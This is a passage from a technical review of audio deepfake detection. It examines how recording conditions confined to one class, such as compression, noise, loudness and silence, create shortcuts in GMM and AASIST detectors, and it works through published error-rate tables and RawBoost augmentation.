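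With noise or MP3 compression applied only to the genuine files, the old GMM reached an EER of 0.00%, better than the 0.83% of the best AASIST run on unaltered data. A developer who saw only the intensified results would conclude that the detectors were excellent. Sahidullah and colleagues warn that a 0% error rate does not mean a classification task is solved, since the rate depends on which irrelevant differences the dataset contains.

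The other alterations had more varied effects. Zeroing the pauses reversed most of the GMM's decisions when the bias switched classes, but the neural detector's EER was 35.67% in one direction and only 3.52% in the other. Shim and colleagues link this gap to a difference in how the two classes respond to changes in silence. Mu-law encoding also reversed the GMM's decisions, while the neural detector's EER was 48.54%. That is arguably worse than an EER of 99.98%, which a developer with a few labelled files could discover and correct by reversing the decisions. At 48.54%, reversing them gains almost nothing, because the evidence from the encoding and the evidence from the voice roughly cancel out.

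Loudness had little effect on the GMM in any arrangement, probably because a constant gain changes only one of the 60 numbers that describe each window. For the neural detector, the intensified EERs were 1.60% and 0.66%, close to the baseline, but the inverted EERs were 20.66% and 23.86%, at least 14 times the baseline. An ordinary test with the same bias as the training data would therefore have hardly revealed the problem.

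The size of this imbalance is easier to see as a distance between the score distributions. By the earlier bell-curve formula, the neural detector's baseline corresponds to $d=4.4$. The other values are:

| Alteration (neural detector) | $d$, intensified | $d$, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Loudness | 4.3 and 5.0 | 1.6 and 1.4 |
| Mu-law encoding | 4.8 and 5.6 | 0.1 and 0.4 |

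Mu-law encoding raises $d$ by at most 1.2 in the intensified test but lowers it by at least 4.0 in the inverted test. If the shortcut added a fixed number of points to the score, the two changes would be the same size. The shortcut may have replaced some of the evidence from synthesis traces, as the watermark appeared to do. The detector would then lose some of its old ability in both tests, and the shortcut would make up for the loss only in the intensified one. Another possibility is that the scores do not follow bell curves. An EER below 1% depends on a few unusual files, which may stay difficult whatever cue the detector uses.

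Shim and colleagues also ran a regression on the individual scores, in which MP3 compression and noise ranked highest and loudness lowest for each of their three detectors. The 2025 article kept the GMM and used AASIST with RawBoost as its neural detector. This reduced the damage from most inverted biases, but EERs were still above 99% with inverted noise.

### When only some test files carry the condition

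In practice, a condition rarely affects all of one class and none of the other. A call centre might receive some genuine calls and some fake ones through the same lossy codec. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore varied the share of altered files in each class of the test set. They plotted the EERs as heatmaps, with the share of altered spoofed files on the horizontal axis and the share of altered genuine files on the vertical axis. They did this for both detectors, all five alterations and three kinds of training data: unaltered, with all genuine files altered, and with all spoofed files altered.

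At each corner of a map, each test class is either entirely altered or entirely unaltered. If the genuine training files were altered, the intensified case is the corner where all genuine test files and no spoofed ones are altered, and the inverted case is the opposite corner. At the other two corners, either all test files are altered or none are.

The earlier bell-curve example, with $d=3$ and a bonus of 5 points for a condition of the genuine training files, gives an idea of what to expect between the corners. With half of a class altered, its scores form two humps 5 points apart, and the EERs come out as follows:

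| Genuine test files with the condition | No spoofed files with it | Half of spoofed files with it | All spoofed files with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 49% | 84% |
| Half | 4.7% | 42% | 49% |
| All | 0.003% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

In the middle cell, a random half of each class has the condition, so it is not associated with the label in the test data. But the EER is 42%, compared with 6.7% when all files or none have the condition. The bonus gives many spoofed files with the condition higher scores than genuine files without it. A biased detector can therefore still do badly on a balanced test set if the condition varies from file to file.

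The bias can also do harm when it still favors the correct class for most files. If 90% of the genuine files and 10% of the spoofed ones carry the condition, the EER in this example is 8.4%, worse than the 6.7% from synthesis traces alone. The errors come from the 10% of files in each class that break the pattern.

The measured heatmaps have the same general layout. With biased training data, the EER in most of them changes along the diagonal between the intensified and inverted corners. This pattern is clearest for noise, where it appears with both detectors. AASIST with RawBoost is the more robust of the two, although noise affects it strongly as well. With unaltered training data, the EER changes much less. For MP3 compression, noise and zeroed pauses, it rises gradually with the share of altered genuine files, most clearly for the GMM.

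These maps vary only the shares of altered files in the test data. To limit computation, Sahidullah and colleagues always altered all or none of a training class, so the experiments do not show how strong an association has to be in training before a detector relies on it. A codec found in 60% of the spoofed training files and 40% of the genuine ones would be a much weaker cue than any they tested, so the extreme EERs in the tables are not predictions for such a dataset.

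### How far the results carry over

All of the spoofing results come from the 2019 logical access data, which Sahidullah and colleagues list as a limitation. In a less clean dataset, such as one made from internet clips, both classes already vary in noise and compression, so a faint added hiss might be a weaker cue.

The 2019 data also has its own biases. Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Silence* that cutting the longer silences out of the training and test files raises the small AASIST model's EER from 1.39% to 18.65%. Trimming can damage a recording in other ways, but the increase is large enough to suggest that the 1.39% baseline already depended partly on silence. The five alterations therefore added a shortcut to data that probably already contained one.

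The watermark experiment avoided some of this by trimming the silence at the ends of the files, and it tested two newer detectors alongside AASIST. Müller and Debus report EERs of 0.3% for Nes2Net and 0.5% for TCM-ADD when only the spoofed files carried the watermark in training and test. When the genuine test files carried it instead, the EERs were 80.3% and 67.0%. The same two detectors, trained without watermarks, had EERs between 5.4% and 10.8% in every test. The pattern therefore extends beyond the 2023 detectors and audible alterations, but the training data was again the 2019 set.

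Müller and Debus tested their AASIST detectors on other data. On the 2021 telephone recordings, which have no watermarks, the detector trained with watermarked fakes had an EER of 23.0%, against 14.3% for the one trained on the original files. On In-the-Wild, the EERs were 27.4% and 18.7%. A condition that affects only one class in training can thus raise the EER by about nine percentage points on a new dataset where that condition does not occur.

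Real training sets can also contain a codec in only one class. Some recent speech generators produce their audio with a neural codec, so some developers prepare detectors for them by passing genuine recordings through such a codec and labelling the output as spoofed. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that this training leads detectors to associate codec artefacts with the fake class, which would make them more likely to reject genuine speech after ordinary compression. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) similarly found that a detector named X-AASIST gave genuine speech much lower scores when the output of a neural codec called DAC was labelled as spoofed. This labelling was meant to improve the detection of text-to-speech systems that use the same codec, but it did not do so consistently. These cases are less clear-cut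 than MP3 compression, because a neural codec's artefacts resemble those of synthesis.

Shim and colleagues also applied only one alteration at a time, whereas real recordings combine the effects of microphones, rooms, noise and codecs. Their table lists a single EER for each arrangement and doesn't show how much it varies over repeated training runs. A difference such as 1.39% against 1.60% could easily be due to chance, but a rise to 20.66% is very unlikely to be.

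The loudness results need the most careful interpretation because the researchers drew a new target level for every altered file. The altered class therefore had a wide spread of levels, many of which probably also occurred in the other class, so a file's level was only weak evidence of its label. A speech generator that scales every output to the same peak would produce much more uniform levels. If all spoofed training files had the same level and the genuine ones varied, a detector could learn to recognise that level, and the effect might be as strong as with noise. The GMM's stable EERs of 8% to 9% and the neural detector's 21% to 24% do not rule this out for other detectors.

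Rubio and colleagues came closer to testing a constant level in 2026. They rescaled the peaks of test files to a narrow range around 0.65 or 0.45 of full scale. When they rescaled only the spoofed files of the 2019 data, the detection cost of their five detectors rose by 2% to 128%, with the largest increase for a detector whose original cost was only 0.006. By comparison, four seconds of silence at the start of the spoofed files raised one detector's cost 64-fold. But Rubio and colleagues altered only test files, and their detectors had never trained on data in which one class had its own fixed level. They had also scaled all of their input recordings to a common peak. The test therefore measures sensitivity to a new level in one class, not what a detector would learn from a constant difference in loudness between genuine and spoofed training speech.

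## Why genuine and spoofed speech are affected differently

The inverted-bias tests change two groups of files at once. If the spoofed training files and the genuine test files are both MP3-compressed, a high EER could come from what the detector learned in training, from how it scores compressed human speech, or from both. To separate these possibilities, Shim and colleagues' 2024 paper *Beyond Silence* altered only one group of the 2019 logical access data in each experiment: the genuine test files, the spoofed test files, the genuine training files or the spoofed training files. It kept three of the five earlier alterations: MP3 compression and white noise, which had done the most damage, and loudness normalisation, which had done the least.

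### Altering one class of test files

In the test-side experiments, the detector trains on unaltered data, so it cannot learn to associate the alteration with a label. The small AASIST model has a baseline EER of 1.39%.

| Alteration | EER, spoofed test files altered | EER, genuine test files altered |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 1.21% | 8.78% |
| White noise | 0.65% | 35.50% |
| Loudness | 2.23% | 6.73% |

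Noise on genuine speech multiplies the EER by 25, while noise on spoofed speech halves it. Shim and colleagues conclude that the detector links poor audio quality with the spoofed class. This link makes noisy fakes easier to catch and noisy human voices easier to mistake for fakes.

The bell-curve formula from earlier, $\text{EER}=\Phi(-d/2)$, gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. If an alteration shifts one class's scores without changing their spread, $d$ changes by the size of the shift in standard deviations. On that assumption, noise lowers the genuine scores by 3.7 standard deviations and the spoofed scores by 0.6. Both classes move towards "fake", but genuine speech moves about six times as far.

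The EER understates the harm to genuine speakers. By the same formula, at the threshold that gave a 1.39% EER on clean data, the detector would reject about 93% of the genuine recordings that were noisy and 31% of those that were MP3-compressed. It would still accept only 1.39% of the clean fakes.

Shim and colleagues sum up the imbalance with a ratio. As printed, their formula divides a quantity by itself and would always equal 1, but the values they report fit

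$$\text{ratio}=\frac{|\text{EER}_{\text{genuine altered}}-\text{EER}_{\text{original}}|}{|\text{EER}_{\text{spoofed altered}}-\text{EER}_{\text{original}}|}.$$

The ratio is above 1 in every test on untrimmed audio, but its size means little. For the small AASIST trained with RawBoost, the ratio for MP3 compression is 79 because compressing the spoofed files changed the EER by only 0.03 percentage points, from 1.59% to 1.62%. The ratio for noise is only 22, although adding noise to genuine speech raised the EER to 13.27% and compressing it raised the EER only to 3.96%. The ratio also doesn't show whether altering the spoofed files raised or lowered the EER. The difference between the EER with genuine speech altered and the EER with spoofed speech altered is more informative. For the detector in the table, it is 7.6 percentage points for MP3 compression, 34.9 for noise and 4.5 for loudness.

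The imbalance doesn't seem to come only from uneven silence in the 2019 data. When Shim and colleagues cut the longer silences from both training and test files, noise still gave 34.49% on genuine speech and 17.24% on spoofed speech.

### The older detector

Sahidullah and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the LFCC-GMM detector, with all five alterations. The detector's EER on unaltered data is 7.92%. The last two columns below again come from the bell-curve formula, and a negative number means a shift towards "fake".

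| Alteration | EER, spoofed test files altered | EER, genuine test files altered | Implied shift, spoofed scores | Implied shift, genuine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 4.01% | 61.26% | −0.7 | −3.4 |
| White noise | 21.06% | 32.28% | +1.2 | −1.9 |
| Loudness | 8.28% | 8.32% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 1.82% | 87.18% | −1.4 | −5.1 |
| Mu-law encoding | 4.72% | 12.92% | −0.5 | −0.6 |

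The implied shifts are only estimates, but they can be checked against the EER that Sahidullah and colleagues measured when both classes of test files carried the alteration. Adding an alteration's two shifts predicts this EER to within four percentage points for all five alterations. For noise, the prediction is 56% and the measured value is 52.55%.

MP3 compression, zeroed pauses and mu-law encoding fit the pattern that degraded audio looks fake, but noise does not. Noise lowers the GMM's scores for genuine speech and raises them for spoofed speech, so the two distributions largely overlap. If the GMM had simply treated noise as a sign of synthesis, its EER on noisy fakes would have fallen, as AASIST's did. Instead, noise seems to have obscured the features that the GMM uses to separate genuine from spoofed speech. LFCCs use logarithms of energy, so quiet frequency bands count as much as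 loud ones, and noise fills the quiet bands first. The resulting vectors probably lie far from both the genuine and the spoofed model.

Zeroed pauses are the opposite extreme. The GMM's EER was 87.18% when the genuine test files had them, even though it had never trained on zeroed files. A model fitted to microphone recordings gives exact digital silence a very low likelihood.

### Altering one class of training files

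For the training-side experiments, Shim and colleagues altered one class of training files and left all the test files clean. They used the small AASIST with RawBoost and tested it on the 2019 evaluation set and the two 2021 sets.

| Training files altered | 2019 logical access | 2021 telephone | 2021 deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | 6.42% | 17.48% |
| MP3 compression, genuine | 16.21% | 15.45% | 30.86% |
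| MP3 compression, spoofed | 3.68% | 17.81% | 23.10% |
| White noise, genuine | 71.02% | 62.45% | 62.66% |
| White noise, spoofed | 15.48% | 24.12% | 30.06% |
| Loudness, genuine | 13.05% | 10.66% | 18.70% |
| Loudness, spoofed | 1.82% | 9.49% | 17.97% |

Altering the genuine files does more harm than altering the spoofed files in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is MP3 compression on the 2021 telephone data, where both classes went through codecs. A detector that has learned to treat compression as a sign of synthesis may do especially badly there, though the experiment does not test this.

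A shortcut that adds a fixed number of points to noisy files cannot explain the 71.02% EER in the 2019 column. No test file in that column has added noise, so the ranking would not change and the EER should have stayed at 1.59%. Instead, the spoofed files scored higher than the genuine ones on average, so the detector must have learned something that differs between the two classes even in clean data.

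One plausible explanation is faint noise already present in the data. The genuine 2019 recordings come from a very quiet room, while speech generators can leave faint noise-like traces. Sahidullah and colleagues report that estimated noise levels differ between the two classes in the original 2019 data. A detector trained on noisy genuine files learns to treat hiss as a sign of genuine speech, so if the clean fakes contain slightly more hiss-like noise, they score as more genuine. A detector trained on noisy fakes learns the opposite, which agrees with the faint difference already in the data, so its performance drops less.

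If this is right, it also explains the test-side results for AASIST. Even with ordinary training on the 2019 data, the detector learns to weakly associate degraded audio with the spoofed class. In both training and testing, altering spoofed files fits that association, while altering genuine files conflicts with it. But nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the asymmetry should, for example, shrink in a dataset whose genuine speech is as noisy as its fakes.

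### What the training losses add

Shim and colleagues also plotted how the average loss changed during training, separately for genuine and spoofed files, and found a far lower loss for genuine speech, with and without RawBoost. This is surprising, because a network usually fits the larger class better, and most of the training files are spoofed. Class weights of 0.9 for genuine files and 0.1 for spoofed files roughly cancel that imbalance (2,580 × 0.9 is 2,322, and 22,800 × 0.1 is 2,280), but Shim and colleagues report that a substantial gap remains after accounting for the weights.

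They suggest that genuine speech may be easier to learn, or that a shortcut may be lowering its loss. The curves alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a file with a very low loss hardly changes the network's parameters, which is the mechanism behind gradient starvation. Once the network has fitted the genuine files, the spoofed files drive almost all further learning, and the network learns little more about how varied human speech can be. That would leave it with a narrow model of genuine speech, and noise or compression could easily push a genuine recording outside it.

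One experiment compared loss functions that weight easy and hard files differently, to test whether training favours the spoofed class. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each file by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, a file at $p=0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss and a file at $p=0.5$ keeps 25%, so hard files get relatively more weight. Generalised cross-entropy gives them less weight, because it scales each file's effect on the parameters by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, a file at $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its effect and a file at $p=0.1$ keeps 20%.

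| Loss function | Emphasis, according to Shim and colleagues | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy | Easy files, mostly genuine | 1.35% |
| Cross-entropy | None | 1.39% |
| SuperLoss | Hard files, mostly spoofed | 1.45% |
| CurricularFace | Hard files, mostly spoofed | 1.53% |
| Focal loss | Hard files, mostly spoofed | 1.67% |

The paper treats the ordering of the loss functions by EER as evidence that training already leans too far towards the spoofed class. This is weak evidence, because the EERs span only 0.32 percentage points, less than the difference that the random starting point of training alone can cause. The paper also reports only the best EER for each loss function. SuperLoss is in the wrong group, since its inventors designed it to reduce the weight of hard examples. The comparison of loss functions therefore adds very little to what the loss curves show.

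### The regression of scores on bias

An EER cannot show whether the genuine scores fell or the spoofed scores rose. In 2023, Shim and colleagues hoped to find out by fitting the linear model described earlier to the individual scores, separately for each detector and alteration. Each fit covered the unaltered arrangement and the four biased ones. They set the model's two bias coefficients to $\beta^{\text{spf}}=\beta^*$ and $\beta^{\text{gen}}=-\beta^*$, so a single number describes the bias. The distance between the class means is then $d+2\beta^*$ when the bias is intensified and $d-2\beta^*$ when it is inverted.

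| Alteration | GMM, $d$ | GMM, $\beta^*$ | Small AASIST, $d$ | Small AASIST, $\beta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.287 | 0.513 | 0.623 | 0.379 |
| White noise | 0.120 | 0.533 | 0.501 | 0.598 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 0.243 | 0.341 | 2.141 | 0.089 |
| Mu-law encoding | 0.549 | 0.173 | 1.760 | 0.236 |
| Loudness | 0.806 | 0.002 | 0.625 | 0.008 |

Every $\beta^*$ is positive, so the model correctly predicts that intensified bias helps and inverted bias hurts. Where $2\beta^*$ is larger than $d$, it also predicts that the classes swap places. This happens for the GMM with MP3 compression, noise and zeroed pauses, and the measured EERs were indeed far above 50%.

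The predicted sizes are badly off. For the GMM with MP3 compression, the residual variance is 0.781, a standard deviation of 0.884. The intensified distance is 0.287 + 1.026 = 1.313, and

$$\text{EER}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.313}{2\times 0.884}\right)\approx 23\%.$$

The measured EER was 0.00%. The inverted distance is −0.739, which gives a predicted EER of 66%, while the measured values were 97.85% and 99.99%. Even for unaltered data, the model predicts 44%, against a measured 7.92%. The researchers standardised the scores of each arrangement separately, then fitted one slope and one variance to all five. Variation that the straight line doesn't explain goes into the residual variance, which widens the predicted bell curves and pulls every predicted EER towards 50%. The regression can therefore indicate the direction of an effect, and perhaps the ranking of the alterations, but not the size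 of the effect.

The ranking also has a flaw. The small AASIST has a $\beta^*$ of 0.008 for loudness, practically zero, yet its EER rose above 20% when the loudness bias was inverted. Shim and colleagues warn that a small coefficient does not rule out an effect in an individual arrangement.

The paper lists identical EERs for the LCNN and AASIST, but its coefficients for the two detectors differ, for example 0.588 and 0.379 for MP3 compression. The detectors therefore cannot have produced the same scores, and one column of EERs is probably a copying error. The figures seem to belong to AASIST, because *Beyond Silence* reports the same 1.39% baseline for the small AASIST.

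The regression cannot show which class matters more, because setting the two coefficients to equal and opposite values assumes the answer. Because the two terms cancel, the same restriction also wrongly implies that altering one class of test files has no effect on a detector trained on clean data. The GMM's EER rose from 7.92% to 61.26% when only the genuine test files were compressed.

### The dispute over which class matters more

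The 2023 paper claims that altering the spoofed training files affects neural detectors more than altering the genuine ones. Sahidullah and colleagues repeat this claim in 2025. *Beyond Silence*, by some of the same researchers, concludes that genuine speech is the fragile class, and its results on training data suggest the opposite of the 2023 claim.

The 2023 claim comes from comparing the two inverted arrangements, which differ in both the class altered in training and the class altered in testing. Altered genuine test files raise the EER even without training bias, so the comparison can make the spoofed training files look more important than they are.

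A fairer comparison holds the test files fixed and changes only the training files. Sahidullah and colleagues' results allow this, although they don't make the comparison themselves. Take zeroed pauses and the GMM:

- With zeroed genuine test files, the EER was 87.18% after clean training and 90.53% after training on zeroed fakes.
- With zeroed spoofed test files, it was 1.82% after clean training and 81.67% after training on zeroed genuine speech.

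Zeroing the genuine training files changed the result enormously, while zeroing the spoofed ones barely changed it. Mu-law encoding shows a smaller difference in the same direction: altering the genuine training files lowers the GMM's $d$ by 4.9, and altering the spoofed ones lowers it by 4.1. MP3 compression and noise show the same pattern, though EERs above 99% make the exact distances unreliable. Loudness has too small an effect to count.

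In most of the tested conditions, a bias in the genuine training speech does more damage than one in the fakes, but zeroed pauses are an exception for AASIST with RawBoost. Training on zeroed fakes raised the EER on zeroed genuine speech from 1.82% to 27.06%, whereas training on zeroed genuine speech raised the EER on zeroed fakes only from 1.56% to 1.90%. With the other four alterations, altering the genuine training files had at least as large an effect as altering the fakes. The 2023 claim therefore holds for pauses in a neural detector, but I would not extend it further.

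### Conditions that make fakes look genuine

Lowering a detector's scores can only cause new errors on genuine speech, while raising them can only cause new errors on fakes. Most of the alterations Shim and colleagues chose lower a neural detector's scores, but other conditions raise them, so this evidence doesn't establish that genuine speech is fragile by nature.

Rubio and colleagues found that leading silence affects genuine and spoofed speech differently. They altered either the spoofed test files alone or both classes. Because the detection cost at their fixed threshold is a weighted sum of the two error rates, the difference between the two results is the part due to genuine speech. For an XLS-R detector trained on 2019 data with RawBoost, adding four seconds of digital silence before the spoofed files raised the cost to 63.7 times its original value. When the genuine files got the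 silence too, the cost was 63.1 times the original, because the detector rejected slightly fewer genuine files than before. It had evidently learned to treat a long opening silence as a sign of genuine speech.

Whether noise does more harm on fake or genuine speech can depend greatly on the detector's training. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, the same detector's cost increased by 5.2 times its original value with noisy fakes and by 5.1 times with noise on both classes, so the harm again came from the fakes. For a second detector, whose training data also included ASVspoof 5, the increases were 1.4 times with noisy fakes and 49.7 times with noise on both classes, so nearly all the harm came from genuine speech. The original costs were only 0.004 and 0.006, which inflates these multiples but does not change which class the harm came from.

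Neural codecs can also make genuine speech look fake or fake speech look genuine. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports two EERs for each codec on the 2019 data, one for coded genuine speech against clean fakes and one for clean genuine speech against coded fakes. At low bit rates, DAC and EnCodec produced a high EER for coded genuine speech and a low one for coded fakes, the same pattern that noise produced with AASIST. X-Codec, which is designed to preserve the meaning of speech as well as its sound, produced the reverse pattern. It left little in genuine speech that AASIST mistook for synthesis, but it removed some of the evidence of synthesis from the fakes.

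Kim and colleagues also traced the shift inside AASIST, which summarises each recording as 160 numbers. They measured how far each summary lies along the line from the average clean genuine recording to the average clean fake. At 0.5 kilobits per second, DAC moved genuine speech almost all the way to the fakes, while the coded fakes hardly moved towards genuine speech. They warn that a low EER on coded fakes does not mean that the codec preserved the synthesis traces, because the codec's own artefacts may have replaced them.

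### The variety of genuine speech

If a detector has a narrow idea of human speech, it should fail on kinds of genuine speech that it has not trained on, even without any deliberate alteration. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, tested this by pairing nine sets of genuine speech with the output of 164 speech generators. They computed a separate EER for each pair. Their three detectors all use XLS-R and trained on the 2019 data, one of them with additional resynthesised speech. These are the average EERs over all the generators:

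| Genuine test speech | Conformer | TCM | SCL (extra training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK, read news sentences | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| EmoFake, emotional speech | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| LibriSpeech, noisy or accented audiobooks | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| In-the-Wild, social media | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| AMI meetings, headset microphone | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 11% | 14% | 14% |
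| FakeAVCeleb, interviews | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, interviews | 22% | 15% | 12% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the genuine speech. For the Conformer detector, the average EER ranges from 1% to 22% depending on the speakers and recording conditions. With the hardest generator for each set of genuine speech, the EER is 40% on VCTK and 98% on the interviews. A conventional test with one source of genuine speech would not show this variation.

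Kwok and colleagues attribute the poor results on interviews to fast speech and noisy public places. Two other factors probably contribute. The genuine speech in the 2019 training data comes from VCTK, so the 1% on VCTK reflects familiarity as well as clean sound. Both interview sets take their genuine speech from VoxCeleb2, which consists of YouTube clips that had already gone through lossy compression. Judging by the test-side results above, that compression alone should make human speech look more fake to a detector trained on clean files. The comparison varies speaking style, room, microphone and codec together, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

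The choice of training data has a similar effect. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector, a frozen WavLM with a small classifier, on two collections. The first combined the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data, which has more than 100 generators but few speakers. The second was the ASVspoof 5 training and development data, which has varied audiobook speech but fewer generators. They tested both detectors on In-the-Wild and counted a file as fake if the detector gave it a probability above 0.5 of being fake. The detector trained on many generators made its errors mainly on genuine speech, while the one trained on varied genuine speech made them mainly on fakes. The first was 71% accurate and the second 75%. Training on both collections raised accuracy to 80%.

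The thresholds that would have equalised the errors were −1.38 for the first detector and 1.45 for the second, measured as $\log_{10}$ of the odds that a file is genuine. The first detector should therefore have called a file fake only when its estimated odds of the file being fake were at least 24 to 1, and the second should have accepted a file as genuine only when its estimated odds of the file being genuine were at least 28 to 1.

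The collections also differ in class balance, with 16 fakes per genuine file in the first and 5.4 in the second. Without class weights, a ratio of 16 to 1 alone shifts the scores by $\log_{10}16\approx1.2$ towards "fake", which is nearly the whole of the first threshold. Class imbalance cannot explain the second threshold, because a ratio of 5.4 to 1 also shifts scores towards "fake" and the detector erred in the other direction. The more varied genuine speech or the narrower choice of generators may explain that error.

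More speakers alone may not help much. *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?* (2026) compared detectors trained on a sequence of datasets, using genuine speech with either high or low speaker diversity. Three of the four training methods did about equally well with both. The paper attributes this to the fakes imitating the same speakers, which means a speaker's identity doesn't indicate whether a clip is genuine. In contrast, a particular microphone, room or codec can easily appear in only one class of a dataset.

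Greater speaker diversity made the fourth method's performance unstable. This method is a one-class approach, designed to gather all genuine speech into one compact region of the network's internal space and treat whatever falls outside as fake. Its instability is relevant to the main recommendation of *Beyond Silence*, that researchers should put more effort into modelling genuine speech, as researchers who detect anomalous sounds do with normal sounds. Genuine speech may be too varied to fit in one compact region, and accents, devices and background noise would add to the variation.

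*AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark of speech deepfake datasets, found that studio-quality scripted speech dominates them. Only two of the speech datasets (7%) explicitly cover different accents, three cover emotional speech, and one covers non-speech vocal sounds such as laughter. A detector trained on such data may mistake ordinary human expressiveness for a sign that the audio is synthetic.

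## How the effect depends on the detector

Detectors trained on the same biased files can have very different error rates. When one class was mu-law encoded in training and the other in testing, the LFCC-GMM had an EER of about 80% and the small AASIST had 42% to 49%. Sahidullah and colleagues repeated the test with a version of AASIST trained with RawBoost, and its EER was about 2%. Some of these differences come from the form in which a detector receives the audio, and some from its training.

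### AASIST with RawBoost

Sahidullah and colleagues altered the 2019 data as before, then trained AASIST on it with RawBoost, which distorts the training waveforms of both classes at random. Its EERs (%) were:

| Alteration | Intensified, genuine | Intensified, spoofed | Inverted, genuine to spoofed | Inverted, spoofed to genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.88 | 0.52 | 35.96 | 36.03 |
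| White noise | 0.22 | 0.01 | 99.82 | 99.95 |
| Loudness | 2.20 | 1.32 | 7.79 | 9.88 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 27.06 |
| Mu-law encoding | 1.98 | 1.62 | 2.26 | 1.64 |

The article calls this network AASIST, but it is almost certainly the light version, which has 85,000 parameters. When only one class of test files is altered, its EERs exactly match those that Shim and colleagues report in *Beyond Silence* for the light version with RawBoost. Its EER on unaltered files is therefore 1.59%, and the fair comparison is with the same light network without RawBoost, which has an EER of 1.39% on those files.

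RawBoost made no real difference to inverted noise, where both versions and the GMM had EERs above 99%. It helped with the other alterations. The inverted EERs for MP3 compression were 94% and 99.93% without RawBoost and about 36% with it. For loudness, they fell from 21–24% to 8–10%. With RawBoost, the mu-law bias had almost no effect.

In the intensified tests, only one class had mu-law encoding, so every training and test file could be classified by the encoding alone. The detector apparently did not use this cue, because its EERs of 1.98% and 1.62% were no better than its baseline. When the cue was noise instead, the EERs fell to 0.22% and 0.01%.

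An EER of 36% is still a very bad result. By the bell-curve formula, the distance between the two classes fell from 4.3 to 0.7, so the MP3 shortcut cancelled most of the evidence from the voice. Reversing the decisions would not help, because the EER is below 50%.

After training on clean files, the same network had an EER of 13.27% when tested with noisy genuine speech and 1.06% with noisy fakes. These figures rose to 99.95% and 99.82% when the noise in training had been on the opposite class, so the noise did not simply hide the synthesis traces.

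The GMM separates genuine from fake speech less clearly than AASIST with RawBoost, so it is less able to offset a shortcut. Sahidullah and colleagues fitted a regression to each detector's scores on the unaltered data, with separate terms for the class, the estimated noise level, the speaker and the attack algorithm. For the GMM, the gap between the classes was 2.83 points, and the standard deviation between attack algorithms was 2.9. Changing the attack could therefore move a score as far as changing from fake to genuine speech. For AASIST with RawBoost, the gap was 9.49 points and the standard deviation was 1.6.

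### Why RawBoost hides mu-law encoding but not white noise

Random distortion of both classes can weaken a shortcut, provided that the distortion resembles the condition, because the condition is then no longer confined to one class. RawBoost was made for telephone speech. As Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, describe it, the method has three parts:

- **Filtering** cuts five frequency bands, each 100 to 1,000 Hz wide, at random positions. It also adds weaker harmonics, as an overloaded amplifier would.
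- **Impulsive noise** changes up to 10% of the samples by random amounts proportional to their own values.
- **Stationary noise** adds a steady hiss at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 40 dB. The hiss starts as white noise and then goes through a random filter of the same kind, which weakens some bands.

A filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours, so after filtering, neither class is limited to the set of values that mu-law encoding allows. RawBoost's impulsive noise also resembles mu-law rounding error, since both grow with the amplitude of the speech. Together, these two effects probably explain why the shortcut disappeared, although nobody has tested them separately.

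RawBoost imitates MP3 compression less closely. The frequency bands it removes resemble the gaps in an MP3 file's spectrum, but MP3 gaps appear and disappear within a file, while RawBoost applies one fixed filter to the whole file. RawBoost also does not reproduce the short silence that MP3 encoding can add at the start.

Added white noise is easiest to detect in the pauses. Filtering leaves a silent stretch silent, and impulsive noise is proportional to the sample values, so it is zero where the samples are zero. Both therefore leave the clean class's pauses quiet, and hiss in a pause still identifies the noisy class. Zeroed pauses also survive, because RawBoost's filters reach back about 30 milliseconds at most and the middle of a longer pause remains exactly zero. This may be why the worst EER for zeroed pauses improved only from 35.67% to 27.06%.

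Of the three RawBoost techniques, only stationary noise puts hiss into pauses, and the biased detectors may not have been trained with it. Shim and colleagues write that they used all three techniques at once, but the three they name (convolutive noise, multi-band filters and Hammerstein systems) are all parts of the filtering technique. Leaving out stationary noise also makes practical sense, because adding it to the other two techniques slightly worsened results on the 2021 telephone data. Tak and colleagues lowered a raw-waveform detector's EER on that data from 9.50% to 5.31% with filtering and impulsive noise, and to 5.39% with all three techniques. Stationary noise alone gave 7.85%. They explain that this data contains no ambient noise.

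Stationary noise would not have removed the shortcut in any case. Suppose RawBoost had added plain white noise at 10 to 40 dB to every training file. Files in the biased class would then have had this noise on top of their own, which ranged from 0 to 30 dB. By a rough calculation, the total noise level alone would still separate the classes with an EER of about 26%, so the cue would be much weaker than before but still useful. RawBoost's actual noise is also filtered, so it leaves some bands quiet that only true white noise fills, and a detector could use this difference too. To hide a noise condition, an augmentation would have to match both its range of levels and its spectrum.

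### Why loudness affects the network more than the GMM

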